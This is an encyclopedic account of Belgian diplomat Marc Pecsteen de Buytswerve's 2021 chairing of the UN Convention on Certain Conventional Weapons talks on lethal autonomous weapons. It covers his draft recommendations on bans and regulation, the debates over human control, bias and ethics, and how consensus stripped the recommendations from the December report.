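# Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve's 2021 chairing of the UN talks on autonomous weapons

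## The forum, the chair and the job he was given

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve is a Belgian diplomat who chaired the 2021 United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva. Once activated, autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further human action; campaigners call them "killer robots". States discuss them in a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) under a 1980 arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Pecsteen's job was to get the group to recommendations that every participating state could accept, in time for the treaty's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The group's report to the conference left out the recommendations he had drafted, and the conference extended the talks into 2022 without opening negotiations on a treaty.

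### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW deals with weapons that, in the words of its full title, may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the convention itself and bans and restrictions in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, which states join separately. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted 125 parties to the convention in 2021. Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, had 96 a year later, according to Hertwig (2022). One protocol banned blinding lasers pre-emptively, which is why China held it up in 2020 as a model for autonomous weapons. Another covers mines and treats anti-personnel mines separately from the rest. Supporters of new law within the CCW have a sixth protocol in mind.

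The states that have joined the treaty, called the High Contracting Parties, normally meet once a year. About every five years they hold a Review Conference to examine the treaty and set future work. They decide by consensus, which means that a text the chair proposes is adopted unless a delegation formally objects. Nobody has to speak in favour, and one state's objection blocks the text however many others support it.

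In 2021 most delegations wanted the group to name "human control" as the standard for the use of force. Because the group decides by consensus, the term stayed out when Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, opposed it, as Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The case for the consensus rule is that the states building these weapons take part, and any text the group adopted would have their assent. Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States were all developing autonomous weapon systems in 2020.

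### The expert group before 2021

CCW states began discussing autonomous weapons at informal expert meetings in 2014. In 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which started work in 2017. The name is a little misleading, since the "experts" are mostly government delegations stating national positions. The group is open to every High Contracting Party, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign organisations also take part.

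The group's original mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", which fell well short of a mandate to negotiate. The group could advise the High Contracting Parties on their options, but only the Parties could decide whether to act.

Since the talks began, states have disagreed about whether existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs these weapons well enough or new rules are needed. Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that considered existing law sufficient in 2020, and Brazil and Venezuela among those that wanted new rules. Much of the disagreement is about whether autonomy helps or hinders the person using the weapon, who is legally required to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected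 harm to civilians against the military gain. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, doubted that anyone could do this with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict. The states developing such systems answered that machines would reduce human error and improve decisions.

In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. They affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that humans, not machines, remain responsible, and that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law. The principles were the group's main result before Pecsteen took over, and states disagreed about their worth. Finland and France thought they were ready for use at the national level. Sri Lanka objected that they were neither intended nor sufficient as a regulatory framework, and Human Rights Watch noted that they largely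 restate existing law.

The group's mandate also grew that year to include, in Bruun's paraphrase, "considering, clarifying and possibly further developing" aspects of the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons. The phrase is deliberately open and can cover a treaty, a political declaration (a joint statement that is not legally binding) or a list of good practices, so states that wanted quite different things could all accept it. Ray Acheson, who edits reports on the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, called it a "rather strained agreement" in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (2021). The High Contracting Parties wanted the resulting recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference.

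Campaigners treated that conference as a deadline. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt a negotiating mandate there or else pursue a treaty in another forum. Austria had already invited all states to a meeting in Vienna in 2021. The next chair would therefore face one camp that could block stronger results in the CCW and another that might take the subject elsewhere if the results were too weak.

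### Pecsteen's career and Belgium's position

Pecsteen came to Geneva as a generalist. According to the Egmont Institute's short curriculum vitae, *Marc Pecsteen* (2020), he joined the Belgian embassy in Buenos Aires in 1991 and went on to Islamabad and Vienna. He worked on UN affairs in the foreign ministry from 1999 and at Belgium's UN mission in New York from 2002 to 2006. He was then consul general in Shanghai, deputy director in the office of the state secretary for European affairs, ambassador in Kigali and a director in the foreign minister's office. None of these posts had disarmament in its title.

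In 2016 he returned to New York as Belgium's ambassador to the UN, and he represented Belgium on the Security Council for most of its 2019–2020 term. He presided over the Council in February 2020, when it adopted four resolutions and three presidential statements. He also chaired its sanctions committee on Somalia (Security Council Report, 2020). Presidential statements need the agreement of all 15 members, and sanctions committees also work by consensus, so he already knew the rule he would later meet in the CCW. *New Permanent Representative of Belgium Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (UN Geneva, 2020) announced his arrival in Geneva in September 2020, and by November Kridelka was signing *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2020) as Belgium's ambassador in New York. UN Geneva (2024) announced Pecsteen's successor, Christophe Payot, in August 2024. Little is on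 public record about what Pecsteen has done since.

Belgium had taken positions of its own on autonomous weapons before 2021. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by Sigurd Schelstraete, an official at the Belgian foreign ministry, lists the country's contributions: a working paper towards a definition in 2017, and in 2019 a discussion paper with Ireland and Luxembourg and the principle on human-machine interaction, one of the 11, which Schelstraete credits Belgium with adding. In 2018 the federal parliament asked the government to work for a worldwide ban on killer robots. In 2020 Belgium joined Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand in a paper that called for limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. The nine states also wanted a human to be able to interrupt the weapon, and to approve any change to its mission.

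A chair sets such positions aside and works for the whole group. Schelstraete counts the 2021 chairmanship as "Belgian input", but Belgium's own delegation kept a low profile that year. Of the nine states behind the 2020 paper, seven submitted joint proposals again, and Germany submitted one with France. Belgium is not named on any national or joint submission in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, although the European Union, of which it is a member, sent one. Pecsteen's paper did take the two-tier approach that Schelstraete lists among Belgium's priorities, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. But he drew the paper's central distinction from a French-German proposal, and several other groups of states had also proposed combining prohibitions with regulations, so the overlap is weak evidence that he was promoting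 his own government's position.

### The dispute over how to meet

Pecsteen inherited a process that had nearly stopped. The group had planned two five-day sessions for 2020, in June and August, under the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš. When the pandemic ruled out the June session, Kārkliņš asked for written comments on the guiding principles instead. Most states, including France and the United States, were willing to continue online or in hybrid form. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing time differences and unequal access to technology. Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person.

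The group agreed to hold two week-long hybrid sessions, in September and November. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had chaired in 2019, replaced Kārkliņš before the September session. Delegates from 56 states took part from 21 to 25 September. Russia stayed away for the first time since the group began. Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* found no public reason for its absence. In the following months Russia insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Neither the November session nor that year's annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties took place.

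Accounts of the cause differ. The United Nations' *Final report of the Preparatory Committee* (2021) attributes the loss of the annual meeting to the pandemic alone, but states including Russia adopted that report by consensus, so it was unlikely to assign blame. Human Rights Watch holds that the argument over the September meeting contributed to the postponement. Hertwig goes furthest, writing that Russia blocked all CCW work under pandemic conditions until April 2021. Bruun writes more cautiously that some states, Russia in particular, "may" have used the formalities to halt the process. The health restrictions were real, and other states also disliked remote meetings, but Russia's refusal to recognise a session that had already taken place is harder to attribute to the pandemic.

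In April 2021 the High Contracting Parties resolved the impasse by consensus. They adopted technical decisions that fixed the year's programme of work, meeting dates and office holders, using a silence procedure, in which a text circulates in writing and takes effect unless a state objects before a deadline. Russia filed its view of the 2020 meetings on 13 April. Gjorgjinski's summary of the September discussions, which included his personal observations, followed on 19 April, and Russia later submitted another paper on the status of a chairperson's summary.

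Pecsteen sent his first letter as chair on 26 April. Over the next two months, the group received more than two dozen written contributions from individual states, the ICRC, campaign groups and new alliances. Brazil, Chile and Mexico made a joint submission, as did Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another came from a group of six whose leaders included Costa Rica and the Philippines, and which grew to 13 by the end of the year.

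The format for discussing all this was still unsettled in June. On 7 June Pecsteen and the presidents-designate of that year's CCW conferences wrote jointly to delegations about meeting arrangements for June and July, and on 11 June he wrote again to announce an informal exchange. It was held online for a few hours a day from 28 June, ending on 2 July according to Acheson and on 5 July according to Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Acheson says the exchange was informal because Russia would not permit a formal session that was not fully in person. Delegations could compare proposals but could not adopt anything. On 7 July Pecsteen wrote to them about the August session, the first formal one of his chairmanship.

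### Twenty days and a chair's powers

The group had a short, crowded formal calendar of three sessions, all in Geneva. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the dates.

| Dates in 2021 | Meeting | Formal working days for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June to early July | Informal online exchange | 0 |
| 3–13 August | First session | 9 |
| 6–8 September | Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference | – |
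| 24 September–1 October | Second session | 6 |
| 2–8 December | Third session | 5 |
| 13–17 December | Sixth Review Conference | – |

Twenty days was more than the group had ever had in one year. It was also the number that states had originally planned for 2020 and 2021 together. The group thus got the full twenty days in 2021, as though the September 2020 week had not happened, which is at least consistent with Russia's view of that week. Fitting in so many days left less time between meetings. Delegations had two months after the second session to consult their capitals, but only a weekend and two working days between the end of the third session and the opening of the Review Conference, so there would be no other session before the conference if they failed to agree in December.

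Within that calendar Pecsteen had considerable freedom over method. A chair proposes the programme of work, decides which questions to put to delegations and consults them in private. He also drafts the text, which is probably his greatest advantage, because delegations then argue over his wording instead of 20 rival papers. Pecsteen used this advantage early, with a first paper dated 6 August, the fourth day of the first session. In September he presented the group's work to the Preparatory Committee, where 16 national delegations or groups of states responded.

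Because the group decided by consensus, Pecsteen could not call a vote or keep a sentence in its report if even one delegation kept objecting. This made it easier to remove text than to keep it. He could publish a summary on his own responsibility, as Gjorgjinski had done, but it would not bind any state. He also could not widen the group's mandate. Even if the group had agreed on a full set of recommendations, they would have gone to the Review Conference as advice, and the same states would have had to reach consensus again there before negotiations could begin.

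## Drafting the chair's paper: what it proposed to ban and to regulate

Pecsteen circulated the first version of his paper on Friday 6 August 2021 and another on Monday 9 August, so delegations could spend the second week of the session going through it. Its long title began "Draft elements on possible consensus recommendations". On 12 August, a day before the session closed, he circulated a list of guiding questions. A revised paper followed on 20 September, four days before the second session, and an addendum on ethics on 29 September, two days before that session ended. The paper does not appear in UNODA's list of the group's official documents and working papers for 2021, so it remained the chair's own draft.

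In the paper, Pecsteen merged proposals from the written contributions into a single set of elements, some on which weapons to ban and others on how to regulate the rest. The most detailed criticism at the time came from Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, a British advocacy group that wants a treaty. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) welcomed the paper for putting this combination of prohibitions and regulations, known as the two-tier approach, at the centre of the talks, but he thought much less of its contents. In an Article 36 podcast later that year, he added that the paper was "completely ambiguous" about whether it described a treaty or a political commitment.

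Acheson (2021) writes in *Disrupting denialism* that a handful of states developing autonomous weapons would have preferred a report that repeated the 11 guiding principles to a paper of this kind. Moyes places India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States outside the two-tier structure, and says that some in this group worried that the chair was exceeding his mandate.

### Fully and partially autonomous weapons

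Pecsteen separated the two tiers by degree of autonomy. The paper treated fully autonomous weapons as unacceptable and defined them as systems "designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control". Partially autonomous weapons could be lawful, subject to regulation.

The wording closely follows a French-German proposal, *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), in which the two governments asked states not to develop, acquire or use lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". The official copy is dated 27 September, but they had submitted their commentary before the August session.

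The reasoning is clearer in France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021). France expected autonomy to enter weapons gradually, so any rule would need a cut-off. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that acts without human supervision or any dependence on a chain of command, either by setting its own objectives or by changing its programme or mission without human validation. France argued that nobody could be sure such a weapon would comply with humanitarian law, and that it would contradict the guiding principles on human responsibility and accountability. With a partially autonomous weapon, commanders first assess the situation, then leave tasks such as identifying and engaging targets to the machine, within a framework they have set. France saw military benefits in these weapons, including a lower risk of collateral damage, and thought national measures could deal with the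 legal and ethical problems.

A narrow ban has an advantage under a consensus rule, because states are more likely to give up weapons they have no plans to build. Moyes called it "strategically vital" that governments accept that some kinds of autonomy make a weapon unacceptable, but he complained that the definition was too weak to mark the boundary.

His practical objection was that using a weapon already implies some control over it. Somebody has to activate it, and on a plain reading that act places it within a framework of command. The ban would then cover only weapons that operate before anyone has decided to use them. In the podcast he gave the example of a weapon that got up and walked off halfway through production. His moral objection was that the ban would miss weapons that belong to a military command but that their users cannot understand, which he argued separates users from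 the consequences of what they do. The legal objection is that humanitarian law places its duties on the people who decide on particular attacks. To judge beforehand what an attack will do, they need to be able to understand the weapon, rely on it, and limit its operation in space and time.

Neither Pecsteen's definition of "fully autonomous" weapons nor France's fuller one makes unpredictability a ground for a ban. A commander might send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, over a district for two hours. The commander has chosen the place and time, but nobody can confidently predict which vehicles the recognition software will pick out. The munition is still not "fully autonomous" under Pecsteen's definition, because nobody designed it to operate outside military command. Under France's definition, it is fully autonomous only if it sets itself new objectives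 or changes its mission.

The munition would still have to meet the French-German proposal's conditions for partially autonomous weapons, and it would fail them. France and Germany wanted commanders and operators to understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. This is a fair answer to part of Moyes's criticism. But the two governments envisaged measures that each state would apply itself, so the state that built the munition would also decide whether it was predictable enough. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that the informal Group of 10, which had grown out of the group of six led by Costa Rica, the Philippines and others, wanted a new CCW protocol to ban weapons without sufficient predictability or explainability outright.

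A case from Libya raised the same difficulty. The political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) recalls headlines that spring about a UN report that lethal autonomous weapons had attacked fighters there in 2020. Some details remained unclear, but even if the report was right, Pecsteen's definition would not have covered the weapons if the force that launched them had decided where and when to launch them.

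Several delegations doubted that levels of autonomy could work as a basis for regulation. Bruun counts Austria, Ireland, Palestine, South Korea and the United States among a majority that preferred to regulate how a weapon is used. Delegations also seemed to be moving towards agreement on banning weapons that cannot be used lawfully, although this added little. The group had already concluded in 2019 that nobody may use such weapons, according to Digital Watch's online guide *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

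States also argued about the word "lethal". India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping it, and France's paper also excluded non-lethal systems. Most delegations wanted to drop it, arguing that a weapon can break humanitarian law without being lethal. Chile wanted to leave the definition until treaty negotiations began. By 2024 the group had a working description that did not distinguish between full and partial autonomy, and Article 36 (2024) welcomed it as a sign of growing agreement on what these weapons are.

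### Humanitarian law and the choice of targets

No delegation disputed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about what it requires of the people using them. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that the law calls for value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine, and they wanted the recommendations to reflect this. The Group of 10 gave the example of recognising surrender, which can depend on body language and local culture that biometric markers would miss. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance.

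Some delegations thought that the September revision moved towards the second view. Sri Lanka (2021) had regarded the August paper as a step forward but called parts of the new one a "setback". It objected mainly to paragraph 5, which presented autonomous functions such as surveillance and self-destruction as aids to compliance with the law. Sri Lanka argued that a self-destruct mechanism does not solve the problem of a weapon that nobody controls. It asked Pecsteen to balance the risks against the benefits and to mention that human control is central.

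In May 2021 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, announced a new position on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* summarises it as a ban on unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and regulation of the rest. The ICRC (2022) places this in a longer series of proposals to limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use the weapons.

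One of these limits would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, but a house becomes one when soldiers occupy it and may stop being one when they leave. An autonomous weapon may strike some time after activation, when the commander's information about the house is out of date. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) was still asking the group to restore such a limit to its draft text, and gave the example of an object that returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

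Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported the ICRC's proposed limits in 2021. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether those limits were legally feasible. The ban on targeting people was an especially large step because humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy combatants, so its supporters were asking for a new rule. The ban was hard to fit into a paper that also needed the consent of the minority content with existing law, and Pecsteen left it out.

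### Ethics

The ethics addendum came late, after Austria, the Group of 10 and the Stop Killer Robots campaign had pressed for explicit language. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand argued in a joint submission that states should ask both whether they can use a weapon lawfully and whether they should use it at all. The United States answered on 1 October that autonomous weapons could in some cases raise ethical standards, because they might be more accurate and would protect a state's own soldiers.

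The American case is about results, and better technology would strengthen it, but greater accuracy would not answer much of the opposing case, which objects to treating a person as a set of data points to be matched and attacked. Moyes pressed this objection on the same day in Article 36's *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons* (2021). He said the new paragraphs improved the paper but did not acknowledge that machines identifying people as targets raise a distinct ethical problem. He noted that armed forces do not generally use sentry guns in autonomous mode against people, and that some national policies already separate anti-personnel systems from those aimed at equipment. This suggests that the distinction is workable, though it does not show that governments would accept it as a legal rule. The group left ethics for future work.

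### Human control, responsibility and weapon reviews

Pecsteen made concrete proposals about what people should do while an autonomous weapon is in use, but states could not agree on them or on what to call the human role. The United States, one of the states that kept out the term "human control", has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its own policy since 2012. The two terms can lead to different results, because "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene, while a commander could exercise good judgement in launching a munition and then have no means of recalling it.

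France and Germany opposed a treaty but still used "appropriate/sufficient human control" in their own paper. Under their proposal, people would define the mission, including the types of target and the limits in time and space, and approve any substantial change to it. They would also be able to switch the weapon off, unless this was technically impossible. Brazil, Chile and Mexico pointed out that meaningful human control is not a concept in existing law. They saw this as a reason to write new law, while states that considered existing law sufficient saw it as a reason to leave the term out. A November 2024 draft of the group's text used both rival terms, in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

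The group agreed on the aim regarding responsibility but had trouble with the wording. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States stressed a responsible human chain of command, as did Austria and its six partners. But when delegations reviewed the text in December, Austria and Cuba objected that the chair's term, "human responsibility", has no legal meaning. Delegations suggested alternatives including "individual criminal responsibility" and "individual accountability". The choice matters because a commander may be answerable to superiors for a bad decision that is not a crime, and a state can be responsible for a violation even if no court convicts anyone.

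Weapon reviews seemed easier to agree on. In these reviews, states check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before bringing it into service. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which Moyes's organisation is named, requires the protocol's parties to do this. The group agreed that autonomy makes reviews harder and that states would benefit from sharing good practice. But India regarded reviews as a national matter and so called the chair's paper overly prescriptive. Moyes, by contrast, said the passages on reviews and risk mitigation mostly repeated what states already did or were obliged to do. He suspected that Pecsteen had included much of this to satisfy the United Kingdom, and thought the paper could be cut by half without losing any meaning.

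### The paragraph on algorithmic bias

In 2019 the group had listed possible bias in data sets only as a subject for further study. In August 2021 Pecsteen wrote that the data sets behind algorithms "can perpetuate or amplify social biases", including gender and racial biases, and that this affects compliance with international law.

According to Acheson, thirteen states, the ICRC and the Stop Killer Robots campaign supported the paragraph. Seven of the states were Latin American, and the others were Austria, Ireland, Palestine, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. India, Russia and the United States opposed it. Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom accepted that bias might be a concern in some circumstances but asked for more study and softer wording.

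Supporters argued on legal grounds that a system trained on unrepresentative data may mistake civilians for combatants more often in some groups than in others. Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) gives two examples. A system might mistake a group that includes women and children with partly covered faces for men of military age, or it might fail to recognise a woman of colour near a fortification as human. Panama told the UN group that such harms were not theoretical. Palestine added that a victim of biased software in civilian life may be able to seek justice, but a person killed by a weapon cannot.

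The opponents answered that the group lacked information and needed further discussion. India also argued that correct programming could remove any bias. Palestine asked whether the states that wanted more studies would stop developing the weapons until the studies were ready. Acheson, who campaigns for a treaty, calls the opponents' arguments "denialism", which is a harsh description of seven states that wanted changes to the wording. The paragraph said only that data sets "can" carry bias, and the evidence from civilian uses such as policing and biometrics was enough to support that. Most of the evidence was of this kind, and nobody had produced error rates for autonomous weapons in combat.

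India's argument about programming is weaker. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace bias to society, to how data is handled and algorithms are designed, and to use in settings the designers did not expect. Careful programming can reduce some of this bias, but a programmer cannot test for a setting nobody has foreseen.

When the group met again in December, the draft report still had substantive sections on the year's discussions. Nigeria warned that "inherent inconsistencies and biases" would lead to inaccuracy and chaos (Acheson, 2021, *Good faith and ambition need apply*). Russia and the United States had argued that it was premature to include bias in consensus recommendations, though it could be a subject for future work. The group could not agree on how to reflect its deliberations, so the paragraph on bias was dropped along with the other recommendations.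 Blanchard and Bruun cite the 2021 report for states' concern about bias, but they are probably referring to the chair's non-binding summary annexed to it.

Argentina, the Philippines and eight other states used the paper's wording on bias almost unchanged in a 2022 proposal for a new protocol, except that they called the biases "unintentional". By 2024 France, which had asked for more study, was raising the same risk, and Belgium had joined eight other states in a working paper devoted to bias. The US Department of Defense had committed in January 2023 to "minimize unintended bias" in its own systems, so American resistance in Geneva does not mean that Washington thought the problem imaginary. The group's draft text of September 2024 mentioned bias in data sets and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In *The issue of bias* (2024), Colijn and Podar objected that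 there are other kinds of bias too. The text was still a draft, and in December 2024 Blanchard and Bruun wrote that bias was missing from the outcome documents of the intergovernmental talks.

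## From the chair's paper to the report: how the recommendations were removed

When the second session closed on 1 October 2021, delegations had discussed at length which weapons to ban and how to regulate the rest. They still had to tell the Review Conference whether the result should be a treaty or something weaker, and what the group should do in 2022. Most of them met again in November at an informal seminar that the French delegation organised. On 22 November Pecsteen circulated a draft report that answered both questions, but the report that the group adopted on 8 December included neither answer.

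### Treaty, declaration or existing law

Most of the states that took a position in September wanted new law. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 20 such states, besides the Non-Aligned Movement. The most active were in two blocs. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay had started the first. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine joined them, followed by Nigeria, which made eleven members. Guatemala and Kazakhstan joined by the end of the year. In December, nine of the first eleven members took turns speaking for the group. Brazil, Chile and Mexico formed the other bloc and also took turns speaking for it. Austria also wanted a treaty.

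The Philippines called existing rules "ill-equipped" for changes in warfare. Ecuador argued that nobody could say clearly how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and that a treaty was the best place to settle the question. Human Rights Watch went further, treating the disagreement over existing law as evidence that the law needs clarifying. The ICRC had warned that without clarification, some states might build and use weapons that others consider unlawful. This is a good argument for clarification, but states could also clarify the law in a non-binding text. Supporters of a treaty replied that only binding international rules would prevent national differences and be enforceable.

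Human Rights Watch also pointed to two precedents. In the 1990s states disagreed about whether existing law already ruled out blinding lasers, but they still adopted a protocol banning them. Cluster munitions have had their own treaty since 2008, and the United States, which is not a party, has carried out only one strike with them since then. The laser ban is the closer precedent for Pecsteen's group because CCW states agreed on it by consensus, whereas states negotiated the cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW, without the countries that did not want it.

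China's position is unclear, so it cannot safely be counted among the states that pressed for a negotiating mandate in 2021. Bruun lists it among the supporters of a treaty, but Human Rights Watch says it took no clear position on whether existing law is adequate. Vincent Boulanin, who covered the talks in 2022 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a Chinese paper from that year that backed a mix of prohibitions and regulations but did not expressly call for a treaty.

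France and Germany wanted a political declaration that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Such a text needs no ratification, and governments that would never join a treaty might accept it. The European Union asked only for "a solid mandate" for the group, which left the legal form open. EU members could hardly have agreed on more, because Austria wanted a treaty and France did not.

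The United States considered a treaty premature because it expected military and humanitarian benefits from autonomy, and it spent much of 2021 promoting a non-binding code of conduct. In 2022 the head of its delegation repeatedly argued that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the limits they need before choosing a legal form for them. Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom held a similar position in 2021. They thought it would be enough to clarify existing law and spell out what states should do to comply with it. In 2022 the United Kingdom proposed a group document on how humanitarian law applies.

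Russia wanted the least change. In its working paper of 27 September, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it argued that existing law covers all weapons and needs no adaptation. It opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. It also disagreed with the Americans, because it thought it was too early to discuss rules of conduct. Russia objected to artificially dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones, an objection that applies fairly directly to the two-tier approach.

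The Russian paper contained some common ground. Russia said it was committed to human control, provided that each state could choose the form. It also accepted that limits on targets, duration and area of use could make autonomous weapons more predictable and help them comply with the law. The ICRC had proposed similar limits, but Russia did not want new international rules to impose them.

India also held that existing law was sufficient and opposed negotiating a treaty. Portugal offered a possible compromise, a non-binding compendium of the relevant law. It would resemble the Montreux Document, which compiles the law on private military companies. Russia was willing to accept a compendium or manual, and several other opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Portugal had said its proposal did not rule out a treaty, but Palestine and the Philippines feared that a compendium would suggest existing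 law was enough. Austria added that academics and civil society had already done the work.

### Pecsteen's two-step plan

Pecsteen tried to give each camp something. Under his draft, the Review Conference would adopt a political declaration, based on the substance of the chair's paper, that recorded the group's progress. It would also give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

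Accounts differ on how strong the second step was. Bruun describes a mandate to work towards adopting an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) quotes a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", and Acheson also understood it as a call to begin negotiations. Even the stronger version did not specify a treaty, because diplomats also use "instrument" for texts without legal force. Russia, for example, was prepared to accept a manual, which Bruun calls a non-binding instrument.

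The vagueness was useful because treaty supporters could regard the mandate as the start of treaty negotiations, while the United States could still argue for a code of conduct. At the final meeting Pecsteen openly asked delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity". The group had done so in 2019 with the phrase "normative and operational framework", but that mandate was only for discussion. The ambiguity would not have lasted as long this time, because states drafting an instrument soon have to decide whether it will be binding.

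India, Turkey and the United States called the political declaration premature as drafted, because it went too far and used language the group had never agreed. They wanted a declaration based on past consensus, such as the 11 guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that merely repeating the principles would ignore the progress made since. Delegations also disagreed about the declaration's purpose. Some would have accepted it as a result in itself. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Ireland and the Group of 11 wanted it only as an interim step, and Switzerland, which did not support a treaty, agreed that it should not be the final outcome.

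The new mandate had broader support. Most of the group accepted that it should go further than the old one. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the Group of 11 and the African Group (represented by Namibia) wanted it to provide for a legally binding instrument. The United States complained on 8 December that the word "instrument" suggested a preference for a treaty, and said the mandate should not prejudge the outcome. Russia rejected Pecsteen's plan altogether and, like India, wanted simply to renew the 2019 mandate.

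Better drafting could meet the American objection. In 2023 CCW states agreed on a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for the group still included the phrase in 2026, when the question of a treaty was still open.

Russia's objection was more basic. In its September paper, it opposed developing a treaty in the group, while calling the CCW the "optimal forum" and advising against taking the subject elsewhere. This closely fits Palestine's complaint during the December session that many who called the CCW the only appropriate forum also said there should be no negotiations in it. The consensus rule favoured Russia's position, because if the talks produced nothing, existing law would continue unchanged, as Russia wanted. Treaty supporters could also block a weak text, but they would then have gained nothing from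 the year's talks.

### The drafts of November and December

Delegations began reading through the November draft on 2 December. According to Acheson, most were flexible for the first two days. The Philippines welcomed this openness and invited "the remaining few" to work for a constructive outcome. On Monday 6 December the group turned to human-machine interaction and responsibility, and on the 7th the United States again argued for its code of conduct. Reaching Critical Will lists a revised draft for each of these two days and a final one for 8 December.

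| Version | Two-step plan | Substantive sections |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report, 22 November | Recommended | In the body of the report |
| First revision, 6 December | Apparently still recommended | In the body |
| Second revision, 7 December | Apparently still recommended | In the body |
| Final draft, 8 December | Removed | In an annex, as a chair's summary |

The plan seems to have survived both revisions, since Bruun's citation for it leads to the second revision, although the citation gives the date as November. This fits Stop Killer Robots' account that the substance disappeared on the last day. Delegations argued over individual paragraphs before then, but Pecsteen appears to have kept the main recommendations in the text until there was no time left to negotiate them.

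He had little to lose by waiting. If he had removed the new mandate on Monday, treaty supporters would have had less reason to accept compromises elsewhere, and Russia would still have objected to the declaration. But waiting left the group only hours to agree on a shorter set of recommendations after the full set failed.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists about 90 interventions for 8 December, followed by ten more under the heading "On procedural report". A procedural report records that a group met and what it considered, without conclusions on the subject. UN Web TV's *10th Meeting* (2021), the recording of the last meeting, runs for just over three hours and includes the adoption of the report.

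Only a few paragraphs remained, which Bruun says delegations saw as the absolute minimum. In one of them, the group stated that it had considered proposals on how to reflect its deliberations, "but no consensus was reached". According to Digital Watch, the group also listed the options delegations had presented, which were a treaty, a political declaration, greater clarity about existing obligations, and no further legal measures. It noted that the 2019 guiding principles "may be further developed and elaborated". It made no recommendation on its own future mandate, so the Review Conference had to settle that question five days later.

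The group submitted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2021/3), but most of its substance was in an annex that the group had not endorsed. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* therefore slightly overstates the failure when it says that Russia and other opponents blocked the group from submitting a report. Many delegations still considered this outcome a serious failure. Sri Lanka's mission to the UN (2021) expressed deep disappointment on 13 December, the first day of the Review Conference.

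### The chair's summary

Pecsteen moved the sections meant for the political declaration into Annex III, titled "Chairperson's summary", which he issued on his sole responsibility. Boulanin writes that Pecsteen "had no choice", which is true if he wanted to keep the material in the record, since the group would not adopt it.

The summary covers the year's discussions on humanitarian law and other applicable international law, state responsibility, human accountability, human-machine interaction and risk mitigation. States can reuse its wording in later proposals but cannot cite it as something the group agreed. A recommendation in the report itself would have meant that every delegation had at least accepted the text.

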